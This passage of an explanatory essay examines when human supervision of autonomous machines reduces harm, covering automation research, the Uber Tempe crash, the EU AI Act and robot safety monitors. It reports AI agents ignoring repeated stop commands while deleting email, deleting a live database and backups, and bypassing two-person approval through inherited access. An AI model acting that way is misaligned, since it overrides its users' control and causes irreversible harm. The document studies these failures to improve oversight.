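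Each machine's expected harm per task is its failure rate $p$ times the damage $D$ that a failure does before it is corrected. Suppose an autonomous machine fails once in a million tasks and does 1,000 units of damage per failure, while a supervised one fails once in 100,000 tasks and does 10. Over a million tasks, the autonomous machine will on average fail once and do 1,000 units of damage, while the supervised machine will fail ten times and do 100 units in total. The autonomous machine therefore does ten times as much harm, even though it fails one-tenth as often.

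The autonomous machine does less expected harm only when

$$p_A D_A < p_S D_S, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p_A}{p_S} < \frac{D_S}{D_A} = \frac{10}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{100}.$$

An unsupervised robot's failure rate must be more than 100 times lower than a supervised one's, or less than one in ten million tasks. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this would take about 30 million tasks without a failure. A fleet of 500 warehouse robots, each doing 300 tasks a day, would need 200 days to complete them, and its software could not change during that time.

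This comparison leaves out the wages and delays that come with supervision. If they add the equivalent of 0.002 units per task, the supervised machine's total rises from 0.0001 to 0.0021 units. The autonomous machine, at 0.001, is then the better choice, and the fourth premise fails.

The hundredfold threshold also depends on the invented damage figures. A car crash is usually over in a moment, so a supervisor can often do little to reduce the damage once the crash has begun. If a driverless car's crashes are no worse than a human driver's, it needs only a lower crash rate to be safer. Waymo's record easily meets that standard for ordinary crashes, but not for faults that every car shares.

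Defense One poses a harder hypothetical case, in which driverless cars prevent 90 per cent of road deaths but a human driver could easily have prevented the rest. Ten deaths instead of 100 would still be a strong argument for driverless cars. Adding a human driver would improve the result only if the driver prevented some of those ten deaths without causing more by intervening at the wrong time.

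Scharre replies that designers can often combine automation with human approval. His example is C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person then confirms each target. The automation reduces $p$, and the human approval reduces $D$ by preventing one wrong shot from leading directly to another. This is a good answer when there is time to confirm the target.

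### When waiting is dangerous

Sometimes an attack is too fast for a person to approve each shot. In *Killer Robots and Autonomous Weapons*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre describes many missiles flying towards a ship just above the water. If 12 missiles will arrive within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship fires at only six of them. The US Navy can therefore switch a ship's defences to a mode that fires automatically. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have such modes. The danger is limited in other ways, because these systems protect occupied ships, bases and vehicles, target objects rather than people, and have crews who can disable them by hand.

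Whether to wait before firing depends on how many of the apparent threats are real. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered the Patriot missile system's "largely automatic" procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for Iraq. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights there, while only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending. American Patriots engaged 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent of the targets engaged, though only about one in 20,000 coalition flights.

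Suppose an extra check would catch half of these mistakes, and that losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through. Let $w$ be the chance that the delay lets a real missile through. Waiting is then better when

$$\frac{2}{11}\times\frac{1}{2} > \frac{9}{11}\,w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < \frac{1}{9}.$$

Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows why the same automatic mode can suit a ship under heavy attack and not a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the Patriot. It also judged the missile defence a "substantial success", with eight of the nine missiles intercepted and probably the ninth as well.

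Financial markets have a similar problem. In May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Researchers dispute the cause, but fast automated trading at least made the fall worse. People were too slow to correct it, so regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that automatically halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In this case, stopping is the safe action. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), also by Scharre, points out that battlefields have no such mechanism. If one side automatically halted its own weapons, the other side could still fire its missiles.

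### Harms too large to average

A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected harm as one death every year. People may reasonably refuse to treat the two as equal if the larger accident would do damage that society could not repair. Scharre similarly argues that the Patriot shootdowns did not change the course of the war, but that an army that lost hundreds of aircraft to its own weapons in one day might be defeated. The hundredth loss would then do more harm than the first, and multiplying the harm of one loss by 100 would underestimate the total.

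Rare disasters are also easy to miss in a safety record. A machine with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people has about a 95 per cent chance of going 50 years without doing so. Its record would then look better than that of a machine that killed one person a year.

Estimates of very small probabilities are often poor too. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. *Columbia* was lost fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers were closer. In an expected-harm calculation, the two estimates would give answers that differ by a factor of 1,000.

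Suppose a designer thinks the autonomous machine's failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. The average is about one in 20,000, nearly all of it from the pessimistic estimate. The machine's expected harm rises from 0.001 units per task to about 0.05, which is 500 times that of the supervised machine. More testing might settle which estimate is right, but designers can usually estimate damage potential sooner, because they know how many missiles a drone carries or how many robots run the same software. They can also reduce that potential without knowing the failure rate. The warehouse owner doesn't know how likely an update is to blind the robots, but can install it on ten of them first, so a fault that appears quickly affects ten robots rather than 500.

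## How well people supervise automated machines

People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never fails, and they get worse at doing its job themselves when they stop practising. Both findings count against the third premise of the argument for limits, that malfunctions are corrected sooner when a person is able to intervene.

- To notice the fault. In the warehouse, a shift leader watching 500 dots on a map has to see that one robot no longer slows down near people.
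- To understand it. A robot that has stopped in an aisle may have a flat battery or may be waiting for an injured worker to move, and the right response differs.
- To have the authority and the means to act. A stop button is little use to someone who needs a manager's permission to press it.
- To have enough time for all of this.

If a supervisor succeeds at each of four steps nine times in ten, provided the earlier steps went well, they correct only $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, of malfunctions.

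### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The operator of an automated chemical plant therefore has little to do until something unusual happens, and then has to take over a process that is already going wrong. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator now gets less practice.

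Bainbridge describes how operators' manual control skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only watched for months may overshoot too, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from the corrections. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but a supervisor responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

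If a company uses a computer because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person supervising it cannot check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's paper is short and relies mainly on reasoning and examples from process plants and cockpits. Later evidence supports some of its argument. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This loss is more worrying for a supervisor, who has to diagnose a problem before acting on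 it.

Doctors may lose skills in a similar way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

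*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the engineering tradition of treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. Bainbridge would probably have agreed, since she found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence. The need for adaptation is a good reason to keep people who can improvise, but it doesn't show that they will notice when they need to.

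### Falling attention

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth tested how long people can keep watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later one.

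Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work to support her claim that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. His results were less drastic, since his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had a jump to find every two or three minutes, while someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for a malfunction.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people supervise an automated system. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while the system dealt with faults on a set of engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which participants were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 80 per cent when it kept switching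 between high and low. In a second experiment, participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the missed faults.

The inequality for when human control is worthwhile assumed that the supervisor always acts. If the supervisor acts on only a fraction $d$ of malfunctions, it becomes

$$p\,d\,[H(t_0) - H(t_1)] > c.$$

Suppose engineers make a machine ten times more reliable, and its supervisor, who now sees few failures, catches 30 per cent of them instead of 80. For every 100 failures of the old machine, the new one has 10, and the supervisor catches 3 failures instead of 80. The benefit of supervision falls by a factor of about 27, while the supervisor's wage stays the same. The machine is still safer than before, because uncaught failures fall from 20 to 7.

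### Over-trust in automated advice

A supervisor who is paying attention may still believe the machine when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had an automated aid that warned them of problems. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect but the gauges were completely reliable. When the aid failed to mention a problem, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

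People can trust a physical robot just as readily. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that the fire was staged, so the result may overstate how readily people would follow a robot in a real one.

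The effect is smaller among professionals, at least in medicine. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled studies of clinical decision aids and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely than no advice did (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent). Such an aid can still improve decisions overall if its advice is usually right.

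People can over-trust AI agents too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their programs were secure. He also points out that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. If a machine errs on one case in 100 and an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those errors, one error gets through per 1,000 cases. That rises to eight if the reviewer defers to the machine and misses eight in ten.

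### How long drivers need to retake control

The best measurements of how long people take to intervene come from automated cars. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The time from the car's request, or from the start of the dangerous event, to the driver's first action averaged about 2.7 seconds, and the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers reacted sooner when the situation was urgent, when the alert was a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised taking over in the same experiment. They reacted later when they were holding a phone or looking away from the road.

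A car at 45 miles an hour covers about 54 m in 2.7 seconds, the average time drivers take to resume control. Designers should not plan around that average, because many drivers take longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing was urgent.

A driver can also have a hand on the wheel without being in control. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers five or seven seconds to avoid an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally made worse manoeuvres. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most of these studies used simulators, and participants usually knew a take-over might come, so drivers on the road may well be slower.

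### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, with one operator behind the wheel whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

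| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg. The software labels her a vehicle that is not in its path. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle, still not in its path. |
| 1.5 | It labels her an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her. |
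| 1.2 | It labels her a bicycle directly in its path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and it holds off braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 39 miles an hour. |

The sensors worked, but two design decisions kept the software from predicting where Herzberg was going. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's movement history whenever it changed the object's label. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane.

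Two more design decisions explain why the car did not brake once it recognised the emergency. Uber worried about false alarms, so the software waited a second before any emergency braking, to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator to this delay. After that second, it would brake hard only if braking within its limit of 7 m/s² could prevent the crash. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gently, leaving any further action to the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average take-over time.

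Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would respond to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

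The operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash and on the same stretch of road. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

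The conditions encouraged inattention. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Until autumn 2017, a second employee had sat beside the driver to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Its rival Cruise used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber already knew that inattention was a risk. Although supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, and had retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

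### Who gets the blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road and lists Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, while the blamed operator protects the technology and its makers. The operator is the person nearest the accident but may have had little control over what the machine did. Elish illustrates this with Three Mile Island and with Air France Flight 447, which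 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood what the plane was doing.

The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's account of operators who take undeserved blame. The operator probably could have prevented the death, and watching television while supervising a two-tonne car is a serious failing. But Uber designed a system that held off braking and relied on her to act, stopped putting a colleague in the car with her, and seldom checked whether she was watching. Elish's cases show that a company can benefit from having a supervisor who cannot prevent much harm, because the supervisor is still held responsible for it. The cases are a few famous accidents, however, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

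In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that tell officials to oversee automated decisions on matters such as bail and benefits. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask, and argues that the promise of oversight makes governments more willing to adopt faulty algorithms. He recommends requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence before it could go ahead.

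This is a strong objection to untested supervision. It is weaker against human control in general, because some forms of supervision would pass Green's test. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the benefit of an algorithm, since the agency can test whether its staff notice planted errors.

### When people try to stop AI agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 incidents from two public databases in which something went wrong between people and AI agents. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They sorted the incidents by how much the agent did between points of human involvement, and put 242 in the high-autonomy group. Five of their 12 kinds of failure correspond closely to what a supervisor needs. An incident can involve more than one kind of failure.

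| Kind of failure | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
| The user could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |

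Failed attempts to regain control appear in 6 per cent of the incidents. This figure does not measure how often such attempts fail, because successful stop commands rarely make the news. It also combines very different events. In many of the 25 low-autonomy cases, a chatbot continued with unwanted behaviour after the user objected. In one high-autonomy case, an agent began deleting the email of a Meta employee who works on AI alignment. It continued despite repeated stop commands from her phone, and had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

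Of the 60 cases in which supervisors lacked time to intervene, 54 involved autonomous agents, a higher share than for any other kind of failure. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues warn against using such counts to infer how common each failure is, partly because the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent and journalists choose what to report. Still, one would expect this pattern from software that can finish a destructive action in less time than a driver sometimes needs to take the wheel.

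An agent can also escape supervision by inheriting its supervisor's permissions. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live cloud systems, but its Kiro agent could bypass that requirement because it inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. The agent took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

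The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in recruitment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable the people in charge to:

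- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. Where appropriate, it calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override.

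These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 covers most of what a supervisor needs, and its mention of over-reliance suggests that its drafters knew the research. Its main omission is the time a supervisor needs to react, since a stop button is no use against a failure that is over in nine seconds. The article also sets no minimum for how many faults a supervisor must catch. A developer might satisfy it with a good display and a written warning about over-reliance, although the students in Skitka's experiment relied too much on automation despite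 being warned.

### What improves supervision

Practice with failures has some of the best support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, though they still did not check everything they should have. Zhang's finding that drivers take over faster the second time also supports practice, but the first time was only minutes earlier in the same experiment, so employers cannot use it to decide how often to repeat the training.

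Supervisors also do better if they sometimes do the work themselves. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy returned control of the gauges to some participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards these participants caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. Bainbridge had similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She advised using simulators to teach general strategies, because people cannot practise handling specific faults that nobody has foreseen.

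An operator's workload should be neither too heavy nor too light. Parasuraman's participants missed failures when they had other tasks, and Mackworth's missed signals when they had nothing else to do. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented most of the decline. Uber's operators had to take a break only after four and a half hours. Shorter shifts alone would not have saved Herzberg, because the operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and was looking at her phone from the start. Alerts also add to the workload, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can delay an operator's response in a crisis.

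After the crash, Uber restored the second employee and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds and report them to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that this "begins to address" the problem. That is plausible, since the operator in Tempe had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. But Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so its later record can't show how much the cameras helped.

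Making people think before they see automated advice helps them reject bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of presenting an AI's suggestions on 199 people. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had to decide first, wait, or ask for the suggestion than when it simply appeared with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so users may turn them off if a company lets them.

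None of these measures gives a person more time to respond than the failure allows. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a process can keep running safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If it cannot, highly practised responses can sometimes gain time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

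## Emergency stops, force limits and independent safety monitors

Some malfunctions are over before a supervisor can react, so engineers also build in automatic limits that hold even when the main software is wrong. The simplest limits cut a machine's power or cap the force it can exert. Others use a small, separate computer to check what the main controller is about to do. These limits work well on machines that are harmless when they stand still, such as the warehouse robot, but less well on a robot that has to keep its balance, because switching it off makes it fall.

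### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, from the manual of the Danish robot-arm maker Universal Robots, distinguishes them by when the robot loses power.

| Category | How the robot stops | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Off |
| 1 | It slows down under control, then loses power | Off |
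| 2 | It slows down under control and holds its position | On |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something nearby. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the company's arms stop this way when they exceed a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. A gentler stop would need a working control system to guide it.

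A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so a later fault could set the robot moving again. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, rules it out as a response to danger, presumably for this reason. Robots that share a workspace with people often wait with their motors powered while someone is near, but a safety function then has to check that they stay still.

A category 1 stop relies on the controller for a short time, and a timer can limit how far the robot travels if the controller fails. Suppose the warehouse robot has 0.6 seconds to brake before a timer cuts its power. If the controller works, the robot stops within 0.375 m. If the controller has frozen and keeps driving the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 0.9 m before it loses power and another 0.375 m while its brakes act, so it stops after about 1.3 m.

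An emergency stop uses the fastest type of stop that suits the machine, and a person has to trigger it. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, by the electric motor maker Kollmorgen, specifies that one person's manual action must be enough. The button therefore speeds up correction only if somebody notices the malfunction and is close enough to press it.

### Why the stop circuit should be separate

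A stop button that sends a message to the main controller works only while the controller is processing messages. If the program freezes, the fault that makes the stop necessary also disables the button. A Meta employee had this problem when her agent was deleting her email, because the commands she sent from her phone went to the same agent, which did not follow them.

A hard-wired emergency stop button bypasses the robot's software and opens the circuit that supplies the motors. This also cuts the current that holds the brakes open, so springs clamp them shut. A broken wire, the circuit's most likely failure, stops the robot in the same way. Engineers often install two such circuits, either of which can stop the robot. Like separately written programs, the two may not fail independently, because a flood or a bad batch of switches can disable both.

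The standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of the safety-related parts of control systems in "performance levels" from a to e. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and level e fewer than one in ten million. If 500 warehouse robots ran continuously, they would accumulate about 4.4 million hours a year, so at level d up to four of their stop systems might fail dangerously each year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a broken stop system does harm only if the robot needs to stop before someone finds the fault.

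Testing a whole robot to establish such low failure rates would take too long, so engineers estimate them from the failure records of the parts. This is practical for a circuit with a few switches and relays that thousands of other machines also use. Complex software has no comparable record, which is another reason to keep it out of the stop circuit.

Stopping a robot does not always end the harm. The brakes that hold up a robot's arm will also keep it pressed against a person's chest. A stalled robot pinned the die-casting operator this way in 1984, so workers also need a way to move a robot that has stopped.

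### How much distance a stop needs

A robot that stops perfectly can still hit someone if it starts to brake too late. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, written for robots that work near people, gives the distance at which the robot has to start reacting. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out the formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

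Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a warehouse robot that is driving towards them at 1.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 m |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | How far it travels while braking | 0.375 m |
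| $C$ | How far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them | Margin |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | Margin |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | Margin |

The first three terms add up to 1.485 m. Margins of 0.2 m for reach and 0.05 m for each measurement error would raise the total to about 1.8 m.

Almost two-thirds of the 1.5 m comes from the person's walking, so the assumed walking speed matters. The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855. If the person were running at 3 m/s, the required distance would be about 2.3 m. The calculation also assumes good brakes. If wear doubled the stopping time to one second, the robot would need almost 2.7 m, and a system still set to 1.5 m would let it hit people.

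A small, slow arm needs much less room. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes an arm moving at 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds and margins of 0.12 m. If the arm slows steadily, it needs about 0.35 m. But the paper assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. If they approached at 1.6 m/s, the distance would be over half a metre.

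Engineers can also turn the formula round to find the highest safe speed at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Let $a$ be the robot's braking deceleration, $T$ its reaction time, $v_h$ the person's speed and $S$ the distance between them. Then

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S-C)} - aT - v_h.$$

The warehouse robot brakes at 3 m/s². Without the margin $C$, it may drive at 1.5 m/s when the person is about 1.5 m away, at 1.0 m/s when they are 1 m away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 0.5 m away. It must have stopped by the time they are 0.16 m away.

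Many installations use a simpler rule. A laser scanner watches an inner "protective field" and an outer "warning field". *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a version in which the robot's speed falls linearly from full at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. With boundaries at 3 m and 1.5 m, the warehouse robot would move at half speed when a person was 2.25 m away.

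Larger fields are safer but make the robot slow down for people who were never going to come near it. That paper addresses this by tracking where people walk and redrawing the fields to match. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses image models to locate people, so that the robot can speed up whenever everyone is far enough away. This saves time, but keeping a safe distance then depends on a learned model that may fail to detect someone.

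### Force and pressure limits

A robot that hands a tool to a person cannot stay 1.5 m away. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press. The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot touches as a spring of stiffness $k$ that can take a force of up to $F_{\max}$. Compressing the spring to that force absorbs an energy of $F_{\max}^2/2k$. If $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, the energy of the collision is $\tfrac12\mu v^2$, where $\mu = m_r m_h/(m_r+m_h)$. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

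$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

With an illustrative force limit of 200 N, stiffness of 25,000 N/m and body mass of 40 kg (not the standard's values), the 90 kg warehouse robot could drive into someone at no more than 0.24 m/s. If only its arm hits them, with an effective mass of 5 kg, the maximum speed is 0.6 m/s. At its normal driving speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot would exert about 1,250 N, roughly six times the force limit. It can therefore rely on force limits when it moves its arm slowly, but has to keep its distance from people when it drives at normal speed.

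The formula also assumes that the collision can push the person backwards. A person standing against a rack cannot move, which has the same effect as a very large mass and lowers the driving limit from 0.24 to 0.13 m/s. The robot must then also stop pushing after contact.

Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. A 100 N push exerts 2 N/cm² through a 50 cm² pad, but 200 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² metal corner. Designers can reduce pressure by rounding edges and adding padding. They can do little about what the robot is holding, and a knife can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper.

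The installer can check these limits with a measuring device that uses a spring and a layer of damping material to simulate the human body. ISO/TS 15066 introduced the method, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that recent biomechanical studies have examined it critically. The measurements cover only the contacts tested, so the choice of worst cases matters as much as the device.

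### How a safety monitor works

Stop buttons and force limits don't restrict the main controller until someone presses the button or the robot touches a person. A safety monitor checks each command before the robot carries it out. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as radioactive sites, recommends that a machine-learning classifier never control motors directly, and that a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily check its output first.

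For the warehouse robot, the check could run ten times a second.

1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command for the next tenth of a second, such as driving on at 1.5 m/s.
2. The monitor reads its own distance sensor. It predicts where the robot would end up if it carried out the command and then braked as hard as possible.
3. If the robot would stop before reaching anything, the monitor passes the command on.
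4. If it would not, the monitor blocks the command, and a simple verified controller applies the brakes.
5. The main controller takes over again when its commands pass the check.

Suppose a rack is 0.6 m ahead. Driving on for a tenth of a second would leave 0.45 m, and the robot needs 0.375 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, driving on would leave only 0.3 m, so the monitor blocks the command and the robot stops 7.5 cm from the rack.

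The monitor allows only commands that leave the robot enough room to stop. If the monitor's measurements and predictions are right, the robot can never reach a position from which it must hit the rack, however bad the main controller's commands are. The monitor also does not need to identify obstacles, because the robot should not drive into any of them. It can therefore still protect a crouching worker whom the image model has labelled as a box.

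An independent safety monitor makes formal verification practical, because engineers need to prove only the monitor and the braking controller correct. The white paper similarly advises engineers to use their strongest methods on the most critical components. The Therac-20's interlocks and Volvo's simulations of its emergency brakes suggest that such independent safeguards work.

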